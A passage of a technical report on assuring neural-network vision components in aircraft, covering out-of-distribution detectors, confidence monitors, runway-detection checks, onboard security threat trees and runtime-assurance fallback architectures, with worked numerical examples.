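Engineers set aside some of the training images as a calibration set. They then choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how strange an image is compared with the rest of the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos compute this score with two kinds of neural network. One is a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs familiar images better than strange ones. The other maps familiar images close to a central point, and the distance from that point serves as the score.

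In operation, the software scores each new image and calculates its p-value:

p = (calibration images at least as strange as the new one) / (all calibration images)

If 8 of 1,000 calibration images are at least as strange as the new one, p is 0.008. With an alarm threshold of 0.01, the software would flag the image. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability of a false alarm is at most about the threshold. This guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, even a poor one.

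A 1 per cent false alarm rate is still too high for a camera. At 30 images per second, it would mean 18 false alarms a minute. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the p-values of several images into one quantity, called a martingale, which becomes large only if many of them are small. One version multiplies a factor for each image:

M = c·p₁^(c−1) × c·p₂^(c−1) × … × c·pₙ^(c−1), with c between 0 and 1

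With c = 0.5, an image with p = 0.01 multiplies M by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Five images in a row with p = 0.01 raise M from 1 to 3,125. If the images were ordinary and their p-values independent, the chance of M ever reaching that value would be at most 1 in 3,125.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the method in a driving simulator, on an emergency braking system whose camera network misjudged distances in heavy rain. The detector gave very few false alarms and recognised the unfamiliar conditions in less than a second. It also detected lines that an attacker painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. A delay of up to a second would be acceptable in some uses, but it could take up half the taxiing aircraft's two-second horizon.

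The guarantee covers false alarms only. It gives no limit on how many unfamiliar images the detector misses, and a familiar image can still cause an error. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, also considered out-of-distribution detection in CoDANN II (2021), their second joint report on design assurance for neural networks. Its importance for a safety assessment becomes clear from an approximate sum:

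error rate ≈ e + q × m × u

Here e is the error rate on familiar images, q is the share of unfamiliar images, m is the share of those the detector misses, and u is the error rate on the missed ones. Suppose e is 10⁻⁴, 1 per cent of images are unfamiliar, the detector misses a tenth of them, and the network is wrong on half of the missed ones. The second term is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the first. Engineers can measure e on test data, but q, m and u depend on conditions they did not foresee.

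### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A detector for strange images does not determine whether the vehicle is in danger. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) instead start by proving that a system with a neural network controller is safe under certain assumptions, then monitor those assumptions in operation, as Rushby had recommended. Because sensors cannot always show whether an assumption holds, each monitor produces a probability that it does.

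If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine the outputs of their monitors is to multiply them, M₁ × M₂, so two values of 0.9 give 0.81. This is correct if the monitors are calibrated and the assumptions are independent. A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that when it gives 0.9, the assumption holds 90 per cent of the time.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average calibration error of the product. If the monitors' own calibration errors never exceed e₁ and e₂, and certain independence conditions hold, the average error is at most the larger of these two values:

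4e₁e₂ and √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

For two monitors with calibration errors of at most 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit on the average error is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points, even though this is a favourable case. The actual error may be smaller. The proof of safety may also be too pessimistic, or the model may leave out some of the system's safe behaviour, and either would add to the error.

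The independence conditions are doubtful for monitors that use the same sensor. In the position paper that preceded this work, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin and colleagues describe how murky water could cause an underwater vehicle both to miss an obstacle and to misjudge distances. Suppose two assumptions each hold with a probability of 0.9 and always fail together. If safety requires both, the true probability is 0.9, and multiplying the two gives 0.81, a safe underestimate. If either one is enough, as with redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 0.99, an unsafe overestimate, because the true probability is still 0.9.

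The team tested the method in simulation on an underpowered car that has to gather speed to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and whose fin sometimes jams. They measured how well the monitors separated safe from unsafe cases on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the car, the product scored 0.78 and the better single monitor scored 0.70. For the underwater vehicle, the scores were 0.82 and 0.80, so the combination added little.

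The product's average calibration error was 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. To look for overconfidence, Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the outputs into ten ranges. In the worst range, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in both systems. They then adjusted the monitors to penalise overconfidence. This removed the problem for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed the result for the car, because one monitor became more overconfident when its output was above 90 per cent. A system would rely on such high outputs when deciding to carry on. The team suggests using confidence "as an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

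NASA researchers combined analysis before operation with monitoring in a different way, for an aircraft that tracks a centreline. Their SYSAI framework uses statistical models and simulation runs to find the conditions under which a system meets its requirements. R2U2, a monitor that evaluates logical and probabilistic formulas on a stream of data, can then check during operation whether the aircraft is still within these conditions. The boundary of these conditions is easier to inspect than a network's parameters, but its position depends on how realistic the simulator is.

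### Finding the runway, and checking the answer

More recent studies have moved from taxiing to landing, where an aircraft cannot just stop. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to locate the four corners of a runway in an image. Each network also predicts the likely size of its error for each corner, as a standard deviation in pixels. Software can then calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners and the runway's known dimensions.

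The team does not rely on the predicted uncertainty alone, because a network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. They add a check based on a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Four corners provide eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two surplus measurements make it possible to test whether the corners fit together. The software finds the position that fits them best, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares these points with the network's output:

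T = sum of (difference / predicted standard deviation)²

This simplified form omits the full method's correction for the fitting. If the errors follow the predicted distribution, T exceeds 9.21 in 1 per cent of cases, so 9.21 could serve as an alarm threshold.

The three networks located the corners with average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The network the team examined further was slightly overconfident. Its standard deviations would have to be about 20 per cent larger to match its errors on the validation images. Without this correction, the threshold of 9.21 would produce false alarms in about 4 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

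Valentin and colleagues tested the check by moving the far end of the runway in the network's results by 184 metres, imitating a mistake the network had made. The values of T for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. However, a 184-metre error in runway length is easy to recognise, and the test does not show how small an error the check can find.

The check also weakens when the corner errors are related, which is plausible because all four corners come from one image and one network. If the corners shift together in a way that fits another possible aircraft position, T stays small. For example, a network that mistook a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one could pass the check with four consistent corners.

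Dario and colleagues tested three other monitors on their runway detector. The first uses navigation data to check that the aircraft is within the approach conditions they designed the system for. It follows fixed rules, so engineers could verify it by ordinary methods. The second compares the brightness, saturation and other simple properties of each image with those of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the network resemble those that produced its correct detections.

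The first three numeric columns in the table are percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from them by division, is the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Approach conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
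| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images, most of which the network had interpreted correctly. The errors they caught made up 9.7 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2 per cent. The error rate fell only from 20.2 per cent for all images to 17.7 per cent for the accepted ones.

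The monitor of image properties did better when the team degraded the images. With strong noise it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. A medium level of artificial frosted-glass blur was more dangerous. The network was wrong on 39 per cent of these images. The monitor accepted four-fifths of them, and the network was wrong on 41 per cent of those, so the monitor was slightly worse than no monitor at all. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system.

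### What a calibrated probability covers

All these methods compare new observations with a collection of old ones, and their probabilities are valid only while the two remain alike. For conformal detection, the formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and new images, taken together, must be statistically the same in any order. Rain breaks this condition because all the wet images come at the end. The detector is meant to raise alarms when this happens, but the confidence of a network calibrated in dry weather is no longer valid.

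Calibration is also hard to check at the very high confidence levels that matter most. If confidence is divided into ten equal ranges, the highest runs from 90 to 100 per cent, so the test cannot distinguish a monitor that is right 99 times in 100 from one that is right 999,999 times in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent images without an error.

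Camera images are rarely independent, because successive frames show almost the same scene, with the same light, worn paint and dirt on the lens. Suppose that a network misreads 1 per cent of frames and that a misreading becomes dangerous only if it lasts for five frames. If the errors were independent, the probability of misreading all of any five successive frames would be 10⁻¹⁰. At 30 frames per second, that is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a dirty lens causes all the errors and each lasts for at least five frames, the probability for any five successive frames can be close to 10⁻², a hundred million times higher.

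The methods that combine evidence over time are vulnerable for the same reason. Five nearly identical frames with p = 0.01 raise the martingale to 3,125, although they provide little more evidence than one frame. Cai and Koutsoukos also use the autoencoder to generate several similar images from each frame and calculate a p-value for each image. This makes the detector less sensitive to chance, but the images all show the same scene. The taxiing model could make the opposite mistake and become more certain of a wrong position with every repeated frame.

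Similar images can also distort a test set. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they divided their data, because images of the same runway were too alike for a random division. Their training set contained 6,410 images of only 22 runways, and their test set contained 2,212 images of 79 runways. The measured error rate of 20 per cent would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points if the images were independent, but the uncertainty could be as large as 9 points if the network tended to succeed or fail on a whole runway. Valentin and colleagues divided their images at random, so their validation set probably included runways from the training set. Their calibration results may therefore be too favourable for an airport that the network has never seen.

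Both landing studies evaluate one image at a time, so they do not show how long errors persist. Engineers could find out by recording complete approaches and counting runs of consecutive errors. They could then report failures per approach rather than per frame, which is closer to what a safety assessment needs.

### When the network keeps learning

The networks in these studies did not change during the tests, so the results are direct evidence only for components that do not change in operation. If a component keeps learning in operation, how that affects a monitor depends on what the monitor observes.

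A monitor that compares values inside the network with stored examples may become invalid after any update, because the same image can then produce different internal values. An update also changes the uncertainty that a network predicts for its own output. In both cases, someone would have to recalibrate the monitor after each update, using images that were not used in that update.

A detector that examines only the image is more stable, since updating the network does not alter the image. Its false alarm rate stays valid as long as the surroundings remain the same. But it still compares each image with the original training set, so it would keep flagging snow as unfamiliar even after the network had learned to handle it. It would also give no warning if the network had forgotten how to read signs at dusk, because dusk was in the original data.

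Recalibration also requires correct answers. In the simulator, Asaadi and colleagues could get the aircraft's true position for every image. An aircraft in service would need another source, such as precise satellite navigation, and there is less need for the camera where that source is available and reliable. Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts its error margins after each correct answer arrives. It keeps the long-run share of errors near a chosen value even when conditions change. Because it corrects the margins only after errors have occurred, it is little help with failures that must never happen during the life of a fleet.

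A more cautious approach would be to train a copy of the network that does not control anything, then recalibrate and test the copy before it takes over. Each version would then be frozen while in use. The tests would have to cover old conditions as well as new ones, in case the new training had made the network perform worse in the old ones. Each version would still lack an established failure rate.

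### What simulation can establish

A simulator is well suited to comparing methods because it supplies the aircraft's true position, which no camera can, and can repeat the same approach with and without fog. Engineers can also introduce faults that would be dangerous in a real vehicle, such as the underwater vehicle's jammed fin. If a monitor fails in a simulator, it has a weakness that its designers need to explain. The studies have produced useful negative results of this kind, such as the finding that the image monitor accepted blurred images.

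Success in simulation is harder to interpret. Dario and colleagues trained their network only on synthetic images and so left the real photographs out of their test set. Their results therefore do not show how the detector or its monitors would perform on images from a real camera. The synthetic images had no weather data, and image-processing software added the fog and blur. Valentin and colleagues also call for further tests on real images. The taxiing study covered clear and overcast skies in daylight, but not rain, snow, night or a low sun.

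More simulated flights would not remove these limits, because the tests would still have to match the conditions in service, as Bloomfield and Rushby require. Airport and weather records can show how often common conditions occur, but there may be no records of rare combinations. A condition that nobody thought to program will never occur in the simulation.

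## Assessing security on board

Fog and worn paint affect a taxiing aircraft's camera by chance, but an attacker can search for the conditions that the tests left out. A security risk assessment examines how an attacker could cause a dangerous condition through the aircraft's electronic connections, and whether the protection is sufficient. The virtual qualification authority has to assess both safety and security, and the security assessment is less developed.

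### How engineers assess security before flight

DO-326A, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-202A, describes the security assessment process, and its companion, DO-356A (ED-203A), covers the methods. Engineers first define the system, its purpose, its connections and the people who have access to it. They then list the threat conditions, which are dangerous conditions that deliberate electronic interference could cause or help to cause. A threat condition is as severe as the same condition caused by a fault. For example, a false sign text that sends a pilotless aircraft onto an active runway is equally severe whether a defect or an intruder produced it.

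Next, engineers look for attack paths, the sequences of steps that lead from a point an outsider can reach to a threat condition. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of capability an attacker may need: access, position, knowledge and material. It also describes how aircraft networks are divided into domains for aircraft control, airline information and passengers. The control domain has the strictest security requirements, but some components that link it to the ground also serve the passenger domains, so the domains are not completely separate.

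For each path, engineers choose protection measures, such as access controls, signed software or a gateway that passes data in only one direction. They judge how difficult an attack along the path would be with these measures in place. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is too high for the severity of the threat condition, they add protection and repeat the assessment. Tests must confirm that the measures work.

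The aviation authority makes the final judgement on security. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the FAA's process. The applicant submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the applicant must satisfy the FAA that it has mitigated any potential risks. For some aircraft, the operator must then maintain a network security programme, with plans for controlling access and recovering from incidents.

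GAO's list of good practices includes reassessing security whenever someone modifies the system. This is manageable if modifications are rare, but the rate the Stuttgart group expected for PAFA would require about six reassessments an hour.

### The rules in 2026

EASA's *ED Decision 2020/006/R* (2020) added security to the European certification specifications for large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. The provision for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, obliges manufacturers and suppliers to identify, assess and mitigate security risks, as *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024) explains. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* also requires instructions for keeping security protection effective in service. Applicants can follow DO-326A, which EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) recognises as an acceptable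 means of compliance, or propose another method.

The United States still relies on special conditions, which the FAA writes for individual designs when its general rules do not cover a new feature. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reports a set from June 2026 for Boeing 757-200s with a revised electronic architecture that could allow more access from outside networks. In August 2024, the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed general design standards for transport aircraft, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to assess security risks and plan how to control them, according to Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024). GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July 2026.

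EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced ED-202A in October 2024, though AMC 20-42 still names the older edition. The new edition improved the discussion of change impact analysis, in which engineers determine how a modification affects the existing security assessment. A reconfiguring platform would have to repeat this analysis more often than any other part of the process. EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* lists a planned change to the methods document, ED-203A, with a target date of September 2025. EUROCAE's *ER-042 Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026), a collection of answers to questions from industry, still refers to ED-203A.

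A separate set of EU rules, Part-IS, covers organisations instead of aircraft designs. According to Mondaq's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, Part-IS has required airlines, maintenance organisations and others to manage information security risks that could affect safety since 22 February 2026. These organisations would probably handle many of the updates and signing keys for an aircraft that assessed itself.

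### Generating threat trees from the platform model

Annighoefer and colleagues propose attack trees, also called threat trees, which have a threat condition at the top and the steps that could lead to it below. The software could build such a tree by starting at the affected function and tracing connections in the platform model back to points that an outsider might reach. Each block would need threat propagation rules. One rule might specify what an intruder who controlled the text reader's computer could do to its output. The authority would then calculate the risk and compare it with a limit in the specification, as it does for safety.

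In 2021 there was no well-formalised way to describe how threats spread through avionics, and existing tools needed a lot of manual input to derive a tree. Annighoefer and colleagues call automatic security assessment "quite virgin". The platform model describes the connections engineers intended, but an attacker may use one left open by accident, such as a service interface from development. A generated tree would not include that path unless someone had added the interface to the model.

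### Why the safety calculation does not carry over

Even with a complete model, the authority could not calculate the probability of an attack as it calculates the probability of a hardware failure. A small threat tree for the taxiing aircraft shows why:

```
False sign text reaches the steering program
 ├─ Altered program (both steps needed)
 │    ├─ reach the maintenance connection
 │    └─ get past the software signature check
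 └─ False images (both steps needed)
      ├─ reach the camera network
      └─ get past the message check
```

Suppose that 10 per cent of attempts through the altered program succeed, and 8 per cent of attempts through false images. Suppose also that nine out of ten past attempts used the altered program. If the software treated these figures like failure statistics, it would calculate an average success rate of:

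0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 8% = 9.8%

Engineers now improve the signature check, and the success rate of the first path falls to 0.1 per cent. The same calculation gives:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8% = 0.89%

An attacker who finds the first path blocked can switch to false images, which still succeed 8 per cent of the time, so the risk may have fallen by less than the apparent factor of 11. Hardware faults are different, because making a power supply more reliable does not make the cable beside it more likely to break.

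The probabilities of the steps in an attack path are harder to combine than those of independent failures in a fault tree, which the software can multiply. An attacker takes the steps in order and can often repeat one until it works. If each attempt to get past a check has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, and someone who has found a working method may succeed almost every time afterwards.

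Redundancy also protects less against an attacker. Two replicas that run the same program share its weaknesses, so an intruder who can stop the first can probably stop the second. The same attack may work on every aircraft with that software. A limit on the average failure rate per flight hour does not account for many aircraft having the same problem on one day.

Service experience cannot provide the missing attack rate either. GAO notes that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, but the frequency of attacks depends on who wants to attack and what they know, both of which can change suddenly.

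### What a threat tree can contribute

A threat tree can still be useful if engineers replace the probabilities with grades of difficulty. A path is then at least as difficult as its hardest step, and the threat condition is only as difficult to cause as its easiest path. Suppose getting past the signature check is very difficult and the other three steps are moderately difficult. The altered-program path is then very difficult and the false-image path is moderately difficult, so the overall grade is moderate. Improving the signature check would not change that grade, so engineers can see that the camera network needs attention.

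An onboard tree of this kind could find problems that a fault tree misses. For example, the planner might move the text reader to a computer that also processes maintenance data. The failure rates may not change, so the arrangement passes the safety assessment. But only the partitions would now separate the text reader from an intruder who gained control of the maintenance program. People could approve a rule beforehand that every path to a catastrophic condition must cross at least two different protection measures, and software could then check the arrangement against that rule without estimating any probability.

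The grades come from human judgement and become outdated. Someone may find an easy way past a check that engineers had graded as very difficult to bypass, even though the software and the platform model have not changed. The aircraft would keep using the old grade in its calculations until someone on the ground sent a correction.

Authorities can order changes to aircraft when weaknesses emerge after approval. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that the FAA ordered locking features to be installed on the network interfaces of certain Bombardier aircraft to prevent unauthorised access. The Canadian authority had issued its own directive in January 2025. People identified the problem and imposed the remedy. An onboard assessment could have helped only if its model had described the interfaces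 as accessible to outsiders.

### What self-adaptation adds to the threats

The Stuttgart group has worked on the subject since 2021, mostly on protecting the platform rather than calculating risk. Werthwein, Brunner and Annighöfer (2023), in *A Concept Enabling Cybersecurity for a Self-Adaptive Avionics Platform*, related the platform's protection to DO-326 and DO-356. In 2025, the group presented a case study of the vulnerabilities that self-adaptation adds to PAFA.

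Some of these vulnerabilities arise because a self-configuring platform communicates over more channels and with devices it has no prior reason to trust. Others involve unauthorised access to the software's runtime environment. The most distinctive threat is misuse of the adaptation itself, which could lead to wrong decisions and compromised reconfigurations. For example, an intruder who made a healthy computer appear to have failed could trigger a reconfiguration without access to the planner. Each new configuration might pass the assessment but would leave the aircraft with less spare capacity.

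The case study concludes that conventional security solutions are often inadequate for such a platform. Homolya and colleagues summarise the protections it proposes as blockchain, zero-trust architectures and multilayered security. A blockchain is a shared record in which each entry depends on the previous ones, so later alterations are detectable. In a zero-trust architecture, a device must prove its identity and permissions for each request, even if it is already inside the network. Multilayered security means that an intruder who gets past one protection still faces the others.

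The case study also demonstrates its protections on PAFA, which is useful evidence that they can work on a platform that reconfigures itself. However, a demonstration tests protections against the attacks its designers selected, and a real attacker would look for one they had not considered. *Contemporary Directions in Cybersecurity Avionics Risk Analysis* (Blasch, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still treats zero trust, blockchains and risk scoring as directions for research.

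Zero trust also depends on knowing what belongs to the system. GAO compared the FAA's plan for its ground networks with seven steps recommended by the US standards institute NIST, and found that the plan fully matched only three. The steps it did not fully match included identifying users, devices and the data flows between them. PAFA might have an advantage here, because its platform model already lists the devices and signals. But an attacker who could alter that list could also influence who receives access.

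None of this amounts to the automatic assessment proposed in 2021. Homolya and colleagues list access control, integrity checks and validation of new configurations as security requirements for the cabin system, but do not describe how to calculate the remaining risk.

### Detecting intrusions, verifying integrity and accepting risk

An onboard system could perform three security tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

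| Task | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an intrusion | No known sign of an attack is present | Whether an attack is under way that looks like normal operation |
| Verifying integrity | The software and devices match the approved ones | Whether the approved versions have a weakness |
| Judging residual risk | The remaining risk is low enough for the intended use | Whether the assumptions behind the judgement still hold |

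R2U2, the monitor that evaluates formulas on a stream of flight data, can also detect intrusions. Its developers tested it against several simulated attacks on the DragonEye, a small NASA unmanned aircraft. The monitor received satellite navigation data, commands from the ground station, sensor readings, outputs to the control surfaces and the status of the flight software. Logical formulas can detect suspicious patterns in such data, such as a command that is inappropriate for the current phase of flight. A Bayesian network then estimates the most likely cause.

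Combining several sources in this way helps because a false position may look normal until the software compares it with the aircraft's measured motion. The experiments support the claim that such a monitor can recognise attacks that leave traces in the data, but they do not establish how often it would miss an attacker who knew the formulas and stayed within their limits.

False alarms are another difficulty, because attacks are rare. Suppose one flight in a million is attacked, and a detector catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on one flight in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If every alarm caused a reconfiguration, the detector might create more danger than it prevented, and an attacker could trigger alarms deliberately.

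Verifying integrity is a better defined task. A digital signature can confirm that a program comes from the expected supplier and that nobody has altered it since. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists signed content as a defence for pilots' tablets and integrity audits as a defence for navigation databases. Such an audit can use a Merkle tree, which combines short digital fingerprints of all the data into a single fingerprint that changes if any entry changes.

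Integrity checks do not work well with online learning, because a signature from the ground cannot cover later versions of the sign reader. The aircraft could sign each update itself, but this would confirm only that its own training software produced the update. An attacker could influence the training images without access to that software. Ghazanfari and colleagues also describe visual patterns that can hide an aircraft from a camera system. Placing a misleading pattern on an airport sign might not involve any electronic interference with the aircraft, so it is doubtful that a DO-326A assessment would cover it.

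To judge residual risk, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it. Software can apply a decision that people made beforehand, for instance by rejecting a configuration that removes a required protection measure. But it has no basis for deciding that a newly discovered weakness is tolerable until the next maintenance check. That decision depends on who might exploit the weakness, how quickly it can be repaired and what grounding the aircraft would cost.

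### When the attacker reaches the assessor

An attacker who alters the platform model can defeat the virtual qualification authority without touching its software. Suppose the altered model omits the fact that the text reader's new computer also processes maintenance data. The authority would generate a threat tree without that path, evaluate it correctly and release the arrangement. An attacker who controlled the authority itself could approve any plan and falsify the evidence that investigators would later examine. Breaking into the aircraft would not change an assessment that engineers make on the ground, because the attacker would also have to compromise their computers.

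Signatures protect the parts of the model that engineers complete before flight, such as the failure rates, the function specifications and the required protection measures. The authority could compare the planner's copy with the signed original and reject any difference. But nobody can sign the aircraft's current state in advance, so the devices have to report it, and a compromised device with a valid key can sign a false report.

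A signature also does not establish where a device is. Annighoefer and colleagues consider fraud-resistant localisation unsolved, and suggest that methods from zero trust and trusted computing could help. Location matters for safety too, because two replicas that report being in different equipment bays may be in the same one. Signing keys need protection for as long as the aircraft flies, which Homolya and colleagues note can be decades.

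Isolation limits what an intruder can do after compromising one program. The authority's partition should protect it from other programs, but the authority still has to read plans and model data from the low-DAL planner, which may be easier to compromise. Hostile input is harder to withstand than faulty input, because an attacker can search for an unusual plan that exposes a programming mistake. No partitions separate the functions inside the live execution unit, so an intruder who took over one function might be able to interfere with the others.

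Consensus between the copies of the authority prevents a single compromised copy from releasing a plan. According to a classic result in distributed computing, n participants can agree even without signatures when f of them behave arbitrarily, provided that n is at least 3f + 1. Fifty computers could therefore tolerate up to 16 compromised ones. But all fifty run the same authority software, so an attack that works on one would probably work on more than 16. The copies can also agree on a false model if they all receive the same false data.

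Consensus takes more resources as the model and the number of computers grow. Annighoefer and colleagues expect the usual methods to become infeasible and suggest a hierarchical one, in which computers agree within groups and one computer then represents each group. This would reduce the number of messages but make the representatives more valuable targets.

Using two dissimilar authorities, which certification might require anyway, would make a single weakness less likely to compromise both. But if both relied on the same platform model, one false entry in it could still cause both to make errors. At least one would therefore need its own source of information about the aircraft's connections.

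## Demonstrations and flight tests of monitors with a fallback

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor can switch from an untrusted function to a trusted fallback. The monitor only compares the function's behaviour with limits that engineers fixed before flight. This avoids most of the onboard assessment described so far, such as building a fault tree, grading attack paths or deciding whether a new configuration is acceptable. Runtime assurance is therefore less ambitious than self-assurance, but it is much more mature, with demonstrations, flight tests and one military system in regular service.

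### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

According to Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, monitors with a fallback go back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues introduced to safeguard an experimental controller. The experimental controller keeps control only while a conventional controller could still return the system to safety. The monitor therefore has to switch to the conventional controller some distance before the system reaches the real safety limit.

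Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline. It is moving at 10 metres per second, its heading is 5 degrees off, and it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways in that distance, so braking in a straight line would be too late even if the aircraft began braking on the centreline. At half the speed, it stops in 6.25 metres and drifts about half a metre. The monitor could then wait to brake until the aircraft was almost 1.5 metres from the centreline.

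ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this idea into a set of components with requirements for each.

| Component | Task | Taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks the data that the trusted components use | Rejects an outdated satellite position |
| Complex function | Does the main work without proof that it is safe | A neural network steers by camera |
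| Safety monitor | Compares the behaviour with fixed limits | Calculates whether the aircraft can still stop in time |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Blocks the network's commands |
| Recovery function | Brings the aircraft to a safe state | Brakes to a halt |

The trusted components must meet the DAL that the safety assessment assigns to them. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. A person can replace either the complex function or the recovery function.

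According to ASTM, the architecture could let developers use functions that lack the usual DO-178C evidence, such as components from the car industry. They could also change the complex function after certification with little additional approval work. This is attractive for a network that needs frequent retraining, because the monitor's limits stay the same.

NASA's guidance is stricter. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that developers still assure the untrusted function as far as the rules require, because its interaction with the monitor and the fallback can create hazards. In their view, the monitor needs at least the same level of assurance as the function it observes. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement with a monitor at DAL A and a complex function at DAL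 C. If that function were a neural network, the monitor would not by itself make it acceptable under NASA's approach, because Dmitriev and colleagues found gaps in the methods for neural networks from DAL C upwards.

ASTM first published F3269 in 2017 and still listed the 2021 edition as active in 2026. ASTM only "anticipates" that the standard will provide a way to accept functions that are difficult to certify. An applicant would still need the FAA or EASA to agree to its use as a means of compliance.

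### How many errors the protection may miss

Suppose that a learned function makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the limit for the resulting condition is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The monitor and fallback together may fail to contain at most this share of the errors:

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

That is one error in 10,000. If the condition were catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹, it would be one in a million.

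This allowance has to cover both components. If m is the probability that the monitor misses an error or reacts too late, and f is the probability that the fallback then fails, the requirement is:

m + (1 − m) × f ≤ 10⁻⁴

Engineers could, for example, allow each component to fail about once in 20,000 errors. To demonstrate the combined figure by testing with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 30,000 independent dangerous errors, all contained. At one error per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours. In practice they would have to provoke the errors in a simulator or on a test bench, and the result would be valid only if the provoked errors resembled the real ones.

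The assumed error rate is also uncertain, because Fenn and colleagues know of no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. If the function made a dangerous error every ten hours, whether in haze or after learning something wrong in service, the protection would have to catch all but one in a million of those errors. The monitor's limits would still be correct after the network changed, but the monitor might no longer catch a large enough share of the errors.

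False alarms add to the risk because each of them also activates the fallback. Suppose the fallback fails once in 20,000 uses and the monitor raises a false alarm every ten hours. Failures of the fallback after false alarms would then occur at this rate:

0.1 / 20,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 50 times the limit, even if the monitor never misses a real error. To stay within the limit, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm in 500 hours, and that rate would leave no allowance for other failures.

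Brat and Pai suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may be allowed more false alarms. That is reasonable if the fallback is nearly harmless, such as stopping on an empty taxiway, but not if it is an abrupt manoeuvre near other aircraft. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for several suspicious readings in a row, but an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second travels another 3 metres during a 0.3-second wait.

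### Taxiing with a badly trained network

Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace tested the architecture on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. This is the simulated demonstration that Schweiger and colleagues cite. The safety requirement was to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and a second aim was to avoid unnecessary stops.

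Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline by conventional methods:

- The satellite monitor adds up the velocity measured by GPS to track the aircraft's position. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor detects the painted centreline with conventional image processing. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the satellite monitor's position.
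- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and takes over if both of the others are unavailable. It starts from the best estimate they provided.

The corrections are necessary because small measurement errors accumulate. A constant sideways velocity error of 5 centimetres per second produces a position error of 2 metres in 40 seconds. For the inertial monitor, an acceleration error of 1 centimetre per second squared produces the same position error in 20 seconds, so that monitor can cover only a short gap.

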